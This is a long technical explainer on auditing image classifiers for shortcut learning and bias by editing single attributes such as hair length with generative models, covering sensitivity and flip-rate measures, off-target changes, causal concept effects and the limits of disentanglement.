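# Testing what a neural classifier relies on by editing attributes with generative models

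## The question, and why ordinary test data cannot settle it

Editing attributes with a generative model is a way to find out what a neural classifier relies on. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as smiling or not smiling. A generative model produces pictures, and some can change one attribute of a face, such as hair length, while keeping the rest much the same. The investigator runs the classifier on the face before and after the change. If the output differs and nothing else in the picture changed, the classifier responds to hair length.

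Such a method is needed because developers build classifiers from labelled examples instead of writing the rule that separates the classes. A training procedure adjusts the weights of a neural network (the many numbers in its arithmetic) until the outputs fit the labels, and the network can come to rely on any property of the pictures that improves the fit. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

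The target attribute is what the developers trained the classifier to predict. A tested attribute is any other attribute whose influence on the classifier's output an investigator wants to measure. A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the target that holds in the training data but does not define the target. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that the classifier has come to rely on.

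Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, but relevant if it is to recognise the habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) from those added by careless collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, since a perfectly representative collection would still show most waterbirds near water.

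### Two classifiers with the same score

In an invented example, 95% of the women in a gender classifier's training photographs have long hair and 95% of the men have short hair. Classifier A labels everyone with long hair a woman and everyone with short hair a man. Classifier B uses facial structure and misclassifies 5% of faces, and its output does not depend on hair.

The developer has held back 1,000 women and 1,000 men from the same collection for testing. A gets the 50 short-haired women and the 50 long-haired men wrong. B also gets 100 people wrong, spread evenly over both hair lengths, so both classifiers score 95%. Suppose the investigator edits only the hair in each photograph, making long hair short and short hair long. B never changes its answer, while A changes its answer for all but a few photographs in which the edit leaves the hair at an in-between length.

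| Invented example | Classifier A (hair) | Classifier B (facial structure) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 2,000 test photographs | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the 1,900 people with the usual hair length | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the 100 people with the unusual hair length | 0% | 95% |
| Answer changes when only hair is edited | almost always | never |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules do well on new pictures of the same kind, so a good score on those pictures doesn't show which rule the network uses. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters placed the objects elsewhere.

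The developer also cannot tell from the training data which classifier training has produced. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. In computer vision, medical imaging and several other fields, the resulting networks had equivalent scores on held-out data but behaved differently under more demanding tests. Two training runs on the same data could therefore produce one classifier like A and another like B.

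A may still be more likely. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on artificial images in which two properties both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was always much easier to recover from the network than shape, and shape was always much easier to recover than texture. In each pair, the property that was easier to recover after training had also been easier to recover before it. In a separate experiment on strings of binary digits, an easy property sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. Hair length is probably easier to extract from a photograph than the proportions of a face, so a network could learn a hair rule even where facial structure is the more reliable guide.

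An obvious remedy is to score the classifier separately on the 100 people with the unusual hair length. This works in the invented example, but it requires that somebody already suspects hair, has labelled it, and has enough photographs of such people. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test data tend to repeat the spurious correlations of the training data, so these photographs are often scarce.

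Correlated attributes are a harder problem. Suppose most of the 50 short-haired women also wear no make-up. A classifier that relies on make-up would also fail on most of them, and the investigator would blame hair. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, found such correlations in a well-known test set of parliamentarians' portraits from Scandinavia and Africa. Very few of the men have long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. Earlier testers had measured higher error rates for dark-skinned women on these portraits, but because skin tone and hair length are correlated there, the portraits alone cannot show which is responsible. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared this observational approach with an experiment on generated faces, in which they varied hair length and skin tone separately.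 The observational approach indicated biases by gender and skin colour, while the experiment indicated biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

### What a network encodes and what its decision uses

Another approach is to look inside the network. An investigator can record the numbers that one of its layers produces for each photograph and train a second, usually very simple classifier, called a probe, to predict hair length from them. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes hair length, meaning that its internal numbers contain that information, but the network may not use it to make its decision.

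As a toy example, suppose the second-to-last layer of a gender classifier produces two numbers, *s* for facial structure and *h* for hair length, and the final layer computes the score *a·s + b·h*, with a positive score meaning "woman". Classifier A has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, while classifier B has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A probe recovers hair length equally well from both, since both produce *h*. Editing the hair changes *h* in both classifiers but changes the score only in A.

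Networks encode a lot of information that their task does not require. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, studied networks trained only to identify people. They could predict gender, eyeglasses and hats with over 96% accuracy, using a single internal output for each attribute. This accuracy does not show that the networks use these attributes to identify people.

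Medical researchers have disagreed over this inference. One group found that it could predict patients' race from the internal numbers of a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, and concluded that such networks were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, repeated the procedure with networks that could not have learned anything about race from medical images. They measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.80 for the disease detector, depending on the racial group, 0.77 to 0.79 for a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 for one with random weights. A probe's success is thus necessary but far from sufficient for showing that a decision uses some information. When Glocker, Jones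 and colleagues inspected the disease detector, they found no strong evidence that it used race, though they could not exclude a weak dependence.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed the same gap for text by making a property useless for the task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and did no better on a network trained on ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from pretrained word representations. The recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as settled that a network can hold information, left over from earlier processing, that none of its later steps accesses.

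Here it matters only whether a classifier uses hair length in its decision. A misclassifies a short-haired woman because its decision depends on hair. B may encode her hair length just as accurately, but this does her no harm because B's decision doesn't depend on it. If someone later retrains B's final layer for another purpose, the result is a new classifier that may use the hair information and needs its own test.

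### Why heat maps leave the question open

Heat maps, the most familiar tool for explaining an image classifier, colour each part of a picture by how strongly it influenced the output. For classifier A, the map would correctly highlight the hair, but it would look much the same for a classifier that relied on hair colour. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) point out in *FaceX* that region scores for faces can mark the hair as important without showing that its blondness matters. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) extends this point to the colour, pattern and texture of objects generally. Some attributes, such as the size of the eyes relative to the face, have no clear location to mark.

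Heat maps can also highlight the wrong regions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps on networks they had deliberately trained to rely on known shortcuts. The maps could reveal a visible shortcut, such as a hospital tag, to someone who was already looking for it. They did much worse when the shortcut was a blurred background, and they sometimes suggested a shortcut in networks that had none.

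### Generators, latent codes and edits

Editing the image avoids these problems by changing the property itself. Investigators do this with a generator, a model that produces images and that they can steer to change chosen attributes. The generator produces each image from a list of numbers called the latent code. The same code always gives the same image, and a small change to the code usually gives a slightly different one.

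Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) set out the basic procedure for faces in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random latent codes into images and is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. They also trained an encoder to estimate a photograph's latent code. They then encoded many labelled photographs and found the boundary that best separated the codes of faces with an attribute from the codes of faces without it. The attribute direction is perpendicular to this boundary, and moving a code along it changes mainly that attribute in the generated face.

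Editing a face then means adding a direction to its code. If *z* is the code of a face, *d* is the direction of hair length and *G* is the generator, the original image is *G(z)* and the edited one is *G(z + d)*. In an invented example with three-number codes, *z* might be (0.2, −1.0, 0.7) and *d* might be (0, 0.8, 0.6), so the edited face has the code (0.2, −0.2, 1.3). Real codes have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Adding a fraction of *d* lengthens the hair a little, and subtracting *d* shortens it. Many newer editors use diffusion models, which build up an image by removing noise in steps, but the investigator's task is the same.

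The edited picture is meant to be a counterfactual image, one that differs from the original in a single attribute. In practice, an edit often causes off-target changes, which are changes to anything besides the intended attribute. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, mention that adding glasses to a face can slightly alter the shading around them or the shape of the eyebrows. In the running example, if the edit that shortens a woman's hair also broadens her jaw, classifier B may change its answer from woman to man. The investigator would then wrongly report that B depends on hair.

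### Two forms of the test

One way to use a generator is to choose an attribute in advance, edit it, and measure how the classifier's output changes. Denton and colleagues did this with a classifier that detects smiling, asking questions such as, "Would the smiling prediction change if this person's hair had been longer?" Hair length should make no difference to whether somebody is smiling, so a systematic change in the output suggests that the classifier is using a shortcut. The usual summaries are the sensitivity, which is the average change in the output, and the flip rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes. Because the investigator generates the images, the test can include combinations that are rare in real collections, such as long-haired men.

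The alternative is to edit an image until the classifier's answer changes, then see which attributes had to change. For a woman whom classifier A labels correctly, the smallest edit that produces the answer "man" should be a haircut. For classifier B, it should be a different jaw or brow, with the same hair. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents such a system, StylEx, and applies it to several classifiers, including ones for perceived gender and perceived age. StylEx trains a generator together with the classifier under study, then tries the generator's internal controls one at a time and keeps those that change the classifier's output most. Testing the controls separately matters because an edit that turned a typical woman into a typical man all at once would flip both A and B, and the investigator could not learn which attributes either one relies on.

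Testing a chosen attribute can give a clear answer about that attribute, including a negative one, but it cannot reveal reliance on attributes the investigator did not think of. A search can find unexpected ones. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, searched a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars and runs on top of DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network. The classifier was already about 96% accurate on average, even when they counted pictures with and without railway tracks separately. They first listed the internal features that respond most strongly to the pictures, which is a common approach. This produced "trains", which applies to both classes and so cannot tell them apart. When they instead ranked the features by whether editing them flipped the classifier's answer, railway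 tracks came out near the top, a shortcut that nobody had reported for this pair of classes.

A search returns a set of changed pictures, and somebody still has to say what changed in them. An automatic labelling tool had named this feature "tracks", but the before-and-after pairs showed something narrower, a view from the middle of the railway line looking down the receding rails.

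## Theory: what an edited image can show about a classifier

Suppose an investigator uses a generative model to lengthen the hair in a set of photographs, runs a gender classifier on both versions of each, and finds that the outputs differ. This shows that the classifier relies on hair length only if several assumptions hold, most of them about the generative model rather than the classifier.

### Sensitivity and flip rate

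Let *f(x)* be the classifier's output for an image *x*, here a score between 0 and 1 for "woman", and let *x′* be the edited version. The sensitivity is the mean of *f(x′) − f(x)* over the images tested. If longer hair raises the score from 0.40 to 0.60 in one photograph and from 0.70 to 0.80 in another, the sensitivity is +0.15. Shortening hair should move the score the other way, so an investigator who makes both edits has to report their results separately or reverse the sign of one set before averaging.

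The flip rate is most informative when split by direction. If 1,000 edits change 100 answers from "man" to "woman" and 20 from "woman" to "man", the flip rates are 10% and 2%. Their sum, 12%, measures how often the edit changes the answer, and their difference, 8 percentage points, measures the net shift toward "woman". Flip rates also depend on how close the original scores are to the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip, while a rise from 0.55 to 0.95 does not.

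The sensitivity and the net flip rate can both be zero even though many individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

### From a changed output to a conclusion

Anyone who can run a classifier can observe its response to an edited image. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a causal chain in which attributes cause an image and the image causes the classifier's output. The step from image to output is a known computation, but a generator only approximates the real-world process that turns attributes into an image. The uncertainty is therefore whether the edited image differs from the original only in the tested attribute.

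The inference "the output changed, so the classifier relies on hair length" needs five premises:

1. The edit changed hair length.
2. It did not change the target attribute, gender.
3. It changed nothing else that the classifier responds to.
4. The classifier did not react to traces that the generator leaves in its pictures.
5. The edited images are of a kind to which the conclusion is meant to apply.

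Editors sometimes fail to make the intended change. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) report that their editor changed the direction from which an X-ray appeared to have been taken in over 99% of images, but added or removed fluid around the lungs in only 66%. If the classifier's output changes even though the edit failed, something else in the image caused the change. The usual control is to check the edited images for the intended attribute with a separate classifier. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) call this measure effectiveness and warn that the checking classifier may use shortcuts of its own. For example, a hair-length detector trained on photographs in which people with long hair tend to wear make-up might detect long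 hair when the editor has only added lipstick.

If an edit also changes the target attribute, a classifier that correctly responds to that change will look as if it relies on a shortcut, as with the haircut edit that also broadens a woman's jaw. The same problem arises for a smile detector when an edit that adds glasses also lifts the corners of the mouth. To check for this, investigators can have people judge the target attribute in both versions without knowing which one is edited, and some use these labels to correct their results. This check is imperfect for gender because people also judge gender partly by hair.

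An edit may also change attributes it was not meant to change, such as make-up, age, skin tone or the background. Researchers have measured these off-target changes for several editing methods, using attribute detectors or human raters. These measurements cover only the attributes the researchers chose to list, so finding no change in them does not rule out a change in something else.

### Re-generating the image with no edit

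Most editors must first find a latent code that reproduces the photograph, and the reproduction is rarely exact. Bender and colleagues note that one common method for diffusion models smooths the picture and loses fine detail. A classifier may respond to this smoothing even if the hair stays the same.

The control is to pass the photograph through the generator without an edit and use the result as the baseline. If the classifier scores the original photograph 0.40, the unedited reproduction 0.45, and the version with longer hair 0.63, then re-generation accounts for 0.05 of the 0.23 increase and the edit for the remaining 0.18. Monteiro and colleagues measure how far the unedited reproduction departs from the original, a property they call composition. They also repeat the step several times so that small corruptions accumulate and become visible. For an audit, the change in the classifier's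 score matters more than the distance between the pictures, because a corruption that people hardly notice may still change the score.

An editor that always returned the original picture would pass this control perfectly, so the control is useful only together with a check that edits work. It is also hard to apply to editors that use classifier-free guidance, a technique that exaggerates whatever attributes the user requests. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the composition measure for such editors as ill-defined. An edit can also leave traces that an unedited reproduction lacks, such as a blurred edge around the new hair. Editing a similar area of the picture to change an attribute that should not matter gives some protection against this.

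Ordinary distortions involve no generator, so they test whether a classifier is fragile in general, not whether it reacts to a generator's traces. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, with an increasingly strong link in the training data between the fluid and the view of the X-ray. Editing the view changed 11% of answers for the classifier with the weakest link and 47% for the one with the strongest. Mirroring the original X-rays, shifting them slightly or altering their brightness and contrast produced no such rise. The better evidence against generator traces as the explanation is that they used the same editor for all ten classifiers, yet the share of changed answers rose with the strength of the link.

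### Which images the result covers

The last premise is that results on edited images also apply to the images the classifier handles in use. A generator trained mostly on celebrities produces faces that resemble celebrities, and a result on those faces may not hold for passport photographs. An edit can also create combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a beard on a small child. The classifier's response to that picture is real but gives little evidence of how it behaves in use. Other combinations are impossible. Goyal and colleagues point out that one cannot change an attribute alone when another attribute excludes it, as baldness excludes long hair. If there are enough real photographs of an unusual combination, such as men with long hair, the investigator can check whether the classifier's errors on them fit the result of the edits.

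### When the edit also adds make-up

Suppose that lengthening the hair of short-haired people raises the mean score for "woman" by 0.18, measured against the re-generated images. The edit also adds make-up in 30% of the images, and in a separate test, adding make-up alone raises the score by 0.20. If the two effects add, make-up contributes 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and hair contributes the remaining 0.12, so the uncorrected figure overestimates the effect of hair by 50%.

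The subtraction fails if the effects interact, that is, if the effect of make-up depends on the length of the hair. The edit produces longer hair alone in 70% of images and longer hair with make-up in 30%, so the observed effect of 0.18 is 0.7 times the effect of longer hair alone plus 0.3 times the effect of both. Several pairs of effects satisfy this equation, so it can't determine either one.

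| Invented classifier | Hair alone | Make-up alone | Both | Mean change after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Make-up adds nothing once hair is long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Long hair matters only with make-up | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The subtraction gives 0.12 in every row, but this is correct only in the first. In the last row, the classifier does not respond to longer hair on a face without make-up.

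The 70% of images without added make-up would distinguish the three rows, because their mean change would be 0.12, 0.18 or 0. But those faces may differ from the rest. For example, the editor might add make-up mostly to young faces, and the classifier might respond to hair differently on young faces. A better design produces four versions of each face, with short or long hair and with or without make-up, but it requires a make-up edit that doesn't change the hair.

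The correction also depends on counting the make-up accurately. If the detector missed a third of the cases, the true share would be 45% and make-up would account for 0.09, leaving only 0.09 for hair. Some researchers who work with text avoid part of this problem by rewriting each passage twice, so that both versions contain the rewriter's side effects.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the quantity that such a test should estimate. For an attribute *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

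E[*f(I)* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f(I)* | do(*C* = 0)].

Here *I* is an image, E is an average over images, and "do" means setting the attribute while leaving everything else unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare the average score for people with long hair to the average for people without it, and the difference would include the influence of everything that tends to accompany long hair.

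An experiment with pictures of a single coloured bar shows how an attribute's true effect can differ from the plain difference in average scores. The classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the tested attribute is colour. Because the experimenters draw the pictures, they can recolour a bar exactly and calculate the true effect. When 60% of the horizontal and 40% of the vertical training bars were red, the true effect was 0.00, but the plain difference was 0.21. When those shares were 99% and 1%, the true effect was 0.58 and the plain difference was 1.00.

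They then tried to estimate the true effect with a variational autoencoder, a generator trained together with an encoder that turns pictures into codes. One method draws a random code and generates the bar in both colours. The other encodes an existing picture, generates it in the opposite colour, and compares the result with the original. When the true effect was 0.58, the first method gave 0.59 and the second gave 0.30. In another case, where 99% of horizontal bars and 50% of vertical bars were red, the true effect was 0.39 and the estimates were 0.44 and 0.04. An investigator who used only the second method would have concluded that this classifier ignores colour. The second method may do so much worse partly because it compares the generated picture with the original itself, rather than with a regenerated version of the original.

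The true effect of hair color on a classifier is not known for photographs of faces, so Goyal and colleagues used a second generator as the reference when they tested the effect of blond hair on a gender classifier. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blond, the reference gave an effect of 0.523, and their two methods gave 0.585 and 0.513. This is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, because two generators trained on similar photographs may make the same unintended change.

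Goyal and colleagues also propose two checks that can be run without knowing the true effect. The positive control edits the target attribute itself, which should have a large effect. The negative control adds a meaningless label to the data at random and edits that label, which should have no effect. On coloured digits, the measured effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2 for the positive control and 0.003 for the negative control. They caution that failing either check suggests an estimate is badly wrong, but passing both does not prove it correct.

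### Why an unchanged output is weak evidence

The estimate of 0.04, when the true effect is 0.39, is a false null result, which can arise in several ways. The edit may be too weak, or may work in only some of the images. An off-target change may cancel the effect. For example, longer hair may raise the score for "woman" by 0.12 while a faint beard shadow introduced by the same edit lowers it by 0.12. Longer hair may also raise the score for some people and lower it for others, so that the effects cancel in the average. Finally, scores already close to 0 or 1 may be unable to move any further in that direction.

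Redundancy is harder to detect, because it can hide a dependence even when the edit is perfect. For example, a classifier might output "woman" if an image shows either long hair or make-up. Shortening the hair of women who wear make-up would never change its output, so a test on such women would give a sensitivity to hair of zero, even though the classifier relies on hair for everyone without make-up.

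A null result is therefore some evidence only if the edit visibly worked, a positive control changed the classifier's output, and the output changed little for each image as well as on average. It is more convincing if edits made with the same editor have also revealed a planted shortcut of similar strength in another classifier. Even then, the result applies only to the range of edits and the kinds of people tested.

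### Attributes that cause other attributes

The edits described so far are meant to change one attribute and leave all others alone. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) argues that some attributes cause others, so editing one should also change the attributes it affects. The paper uses a structural causal model, which consists of a graph showing which attributes cause which, an equation for each attribute given its causes, and random terms for everything the graph leaves out.

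Their method first uses an encoder *E* to infer a latent code from the photograph *x* and its attributes *a*. The investigator then sets the chosen attribute to its new value, and the equations update any attributes that depend on it, giving a new list *a′*. Finally, the generator *G* produces the edited image *G(E(x, a), a′)*. The baseline is *G(E(x, a), a)*, the image regenerated from the same code and the original attributes. Their measure of bias is the net flip rate, which is the share of images whose classification changes from 0 to 1 minus the share whose classification changes from 1 to 0.

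They applied it to a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as attractive or not. They started with 10,000 test images and excluded those that already had the attribute being tested. In this first experiment, the graph contained no causal links between the edited attributes.

| Change to the image | Labels changed | Net change towards "attractive" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | +1.8 |
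| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | +15.8 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | −2.0 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | +7.3 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | +4.1 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | +16.4 |
| Greater brightness, no generator | 19.2% | −0.1 |

Dash and colleagues conclude that the classifier is biased with respect to both skin and hair colour, but the evidence for skin is much stronger. No hair colour alone produces the five-point net change that they treat as significant, while adding pale skin raises the net change by about 14, 9 and 12 points for black, blond and brown hair. Their bias figures do not include an edit of skin alone, so these differences are the closest available estimate of its net effect. They suggest that the effect may depend on hair colour. In a separate ranking based on editing one attribute at a time, pale skin contributed more than any other attribute to the answer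 "attractive".

The brightness row shows that brightening the pictures changed more labels than any of the edits but pushed almost equally in both directions, so the effect of pale skin is not just a response to brighter pictures. This also casts doubt on the paper's theoretical claim that a classifier with zero bias on this measure is counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a sensitive attribute should not alter the prediction for any individual, but the net flip rate can be zero even if many predictions change, as long as the changes in opposite directions cancel out.

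Dash and colleagues also asked people to pick out the edited image from a pair. The participants were right 50.15% of the time, almost exactly chance. The unedited image in each pair was itself a reproduction by the generator, so the result does not show that either image could pass for a real photograph.

### Ageing and grey hair

Age is an attribute that affects other attributes, such as hair colour. An edit that makes a face older could add wrinkles and leave the hair brown, or it could turn the hair grey as well. The total effect of age on a classifier's output includes the effect of greying hair, while the direct effect is the change in output when hair colour stays fixed. If an attractiveness score falls by 0.20 when the hair is allowed to turn grey and by 0.05 when it is not, the total effect is −0.20 and the direct effect is −0.05. For a classifier that used only hair colour, age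 would have a total effect but no direct effect.

In their second experiment, Dash and colleagues assumed that age affects grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses. The net change was −13.6 points when people were made older and +8.7 points when they were made younger. These are total effects under the assumed graph, so they do not measure how much of the change came from grey hair or glasses.

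Investigators who want to know whether the classifier will treat people differently as they age should measure the total effect. If they want to know which features it uses, they should measure the direct effect, and grey hair is then an off-target change. Medical images raise the same choice. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down. An edit that adds fluid could therefore keep the view or change it too, and Xing and colleagues' editor can do either.

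### What training data cannot guarantee

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a generator trained on unlabelled images cannot learn to separate attributes without further assumptions, however good the generator is and however many images it is trained on. For any generator whose code has a separate, independent number for each attribute, infinitely many others produce exactly the same distribution of images but have codes in which every number affects every attribute.

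For example, suppose a generator uses *z₁* to control hair length and *z₂* to control make-up, with both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the usual bell curve). Define *u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2* and *u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2*. These are also independent and have the same distribution, so a second generator that takes *u₁* and *u₂* as its code and converts them back internally produces the same images equally often. Unlabelled photographs therefore provide no evidence for one generator over the other. But in the second generator, raising *u₁* by 1 while holding *u₂* fixed raises both *z₁* and *z₂* by about 0.71, which lengthens the hair and adds make-up.

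The theorem does not rule out success in practice, since real images have structure that a well-chosen method might exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the models that separated attributes well without using labels. Most face editors use labels, so the theorem does not apply to them. However, labels for hair length don't ensure that the generator leaves an unlabelled attribute unchanged when it edits hair length.

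Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, proved a result that applies even with labels. The images and their labels almost never determine what an edited image should look like, and adding the correct causal graph does not solve the problem. In their example, 40% of older people and 20% of younger people have grey hair. What is the chance that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were older? Three models that fit the same data perfectly give three answers:

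- If age has no influence on hair colour, and a hidden common cause explains the correlation, the chance is 0.
- If age does influence hair colour, but whether somebody is grey when young is unrelated to whether they are grey when old, the chance is 40%.
- If everybody who is grey when young stays grey, those people already supply 20 of the 40 percentage points. The other 20 must come from the 80% who were not grey, so the chance is 25%.

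The second and third models have the same causal graph, and with that graph the data restrict the chance to between 25% and 50%. Pan and Bareinboim propose accepting any editor whose results stay within such bounds for the attributes the user cares about. The bounds are tight for some attributes. For example, age does not influence gender in their graph, so an ageing edit should never change gender.

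Another of their examples bears more directly on testing classifiers. Suppose half of people smile at every age, and smiling is unlabelled. One model keeps the expression unchanged when it makes a face older. Another swaps smiling and neutral expressions when it makes a face older. Both reproduce the data perfectly, because half of the older faces smile in either case.

These results are a bigger problem for measuring total effects than direct ones. Measuring the total effect of age requires knowing how a person's hair would have changed with age, and the photographs do not contain that information. Measuring the direct effect of hair length requires only two pictures that differ in hair length and nothing else that matters, and the investigator can inspect the pictures. The generator's good fit to its training data does not prove that they differ in nothing else that matters.

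Recovering the original image by reversing an edit does not prove that the edit changed only the intended attribute. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that edits to glasses, smiles and mouths could be undone with good recovery of the original face, but notes that this gives no formal guarantee. For example, an editor that always adds make-up when it lengthens hair and removes it when it shortens hair would also recover the original perfectly.

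Later work has found assumptions under which the data do determine the edited image. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) assumes that no hidden factor influences both the attributes and the rest of the image, and that the edit preserves rank order. For a single number, this means that somebody at the 70th percentile before a change stays there after it, and the paper extends the idea to whole images. In the grey-hair example, a similar assumption would select the third model, which gives an answer of 25%.

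The guarantee depends on these assumptions, and images and labels alone cannot confirm that hidden factors are absent. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this for their X-ray editor, which also works on compressed images, so the guarantee does not cover the full image. They tested whether the editor had separated the attributes from everything else. If it had, the code it infers for an X-ray should contain no information about the view, but a simple probe recovered the view from that code with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 is chance.

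## Tests of the editing tools: what they change and what else changes with it

An edit to hair length may also change other attributes, even if the editor was trained on a large dataset or uses a correct causal graph, so investigators have to measure what the editor changes. Knowing how the editor works helps, because unintended changes have different causes in different designs.

### Editors that take a list of labels

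In *AttGAN*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) built a face editor from an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a photograph into a latent code, and the decoder turns that code and a list of attribute labels back into a face. The labels are ones and zeros for attributes such as blond hair or a moustache. To edit a photograph, the user encodes it, changes one label and decodes the latent code with the new labels.

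Photographs of one person that differ in a single attribute are almost impossible to collect, so the training cannot compare an edited face with a correct answer. It uses three penalties instead:

- With the original labels, the decoder should reproduce the photograph, and the penalty is the pixel-by-pixel difference.
- With changed labels, a separate attribute classifier should detect the new values in the edited face.
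- A further network should be unable to tell edited faces from real ones.

The penalty for wrong attributes covers every label on the list, so an edit that adds blond hair should leave gender unchanged if gender is on the list. He and colleagues were responding to an earlier method that represented each attribute as a vector, calculated as the average code of faces with the attribute minus the average code of faces without it. Adding the "blond" vector turned men into women, because most of the blond people in the training photographs were women.

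Attributes not on the list are much less protected. The pixel penalty applies only when the labels stay the same, so it does not penalise make-up that appears when the hair label changes. The attribute classifier learns from the same photographs as the editor. If it recognises long hair partly by make-up, the decoder can lower its penalty by adding make-up. The realism penalty may have the same effect, since a combination that is rare in real photographs is easier to identify as artificial.

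### Directions and style channels

An investigator who has a generator can find an attribute direction by fitting a linear classifier to latent codes, as Denton and colleagues did. The directions for different attributes often overlap. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) reports that the directions for pose and smiling were almost perpendicular to the others, while those for gender, age and glasses were strongly correlated with one another. Adding glasses to a face therefore also changed its apparent age and gender. The longer version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), found the same correlations in both real and generated photographs.

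The usual correction is to remove the overlap. If *d* is the direction for hair length and *m* is the direction for make-up, both of length 1, the corrected direction is

*d′* = *d* − (*d·m*)*m*.

In the earlier example with three-number codes, *d* was (0, 0.8, 0.6). If *m* is (0, 0, 1), the overlap *d·m* is 0.6 and *d′* is (0, 0.8, 0). The linear classifier for make-up computes its score from *m·z*, which doesn't change when a code moves along *d′*. After the same correction, adding glasses no longer altered age or gender. When two attributes need protection and their directions overlap, the investigator has to remove the part of *d* that lies in the plane those directions span, because subtracting the two overlaps separately would remove some of it twice.

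The correction protects only attributes whose directions are known, and it can introduce errors. Suppose hair length and jaw shape each have their own axis in the code. Because the women in the training data have longer hair and narrower jaws, the fitted gender direction is a mixture of the two, (0.6, 0.8). To edit hair without changing gender, an investigator starts with the pure hair direction, (1, 0), and removes its overlap with the gender direction, which gives (0.64, −0.48). The edit now lengthens the hair and makes the jaw more masculine. If a gender classifier uses the same mixture, 0.6 × hair + 0.8 × jaw, its output would not change, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it does not use hair.

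Balancing the faces before fitting the directions avoids this subtraction. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) selects generated faces so that the listed attributes are uncorrelated in the sample. The resulting directions were almost perpendicular, although the method did not require them to be. This suggests that much of the overlap comes from the sample of faces rather than from how the generator arranges its codes.

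StyleGAN, a widely used face generator, converts each latent code into thousands of multipliers, called style channels, each of which strengthens or weakens one internal feature map. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) found individual channels that each change one small region of the face with no visible effect elsewhere, and reports that only a few channels usually control a given attribute. Editing these channels changed other attributes significantly less than editing along directions in StyleGAN's latent codes. An attribute such as age, which shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face, is less likely to have its own channel.

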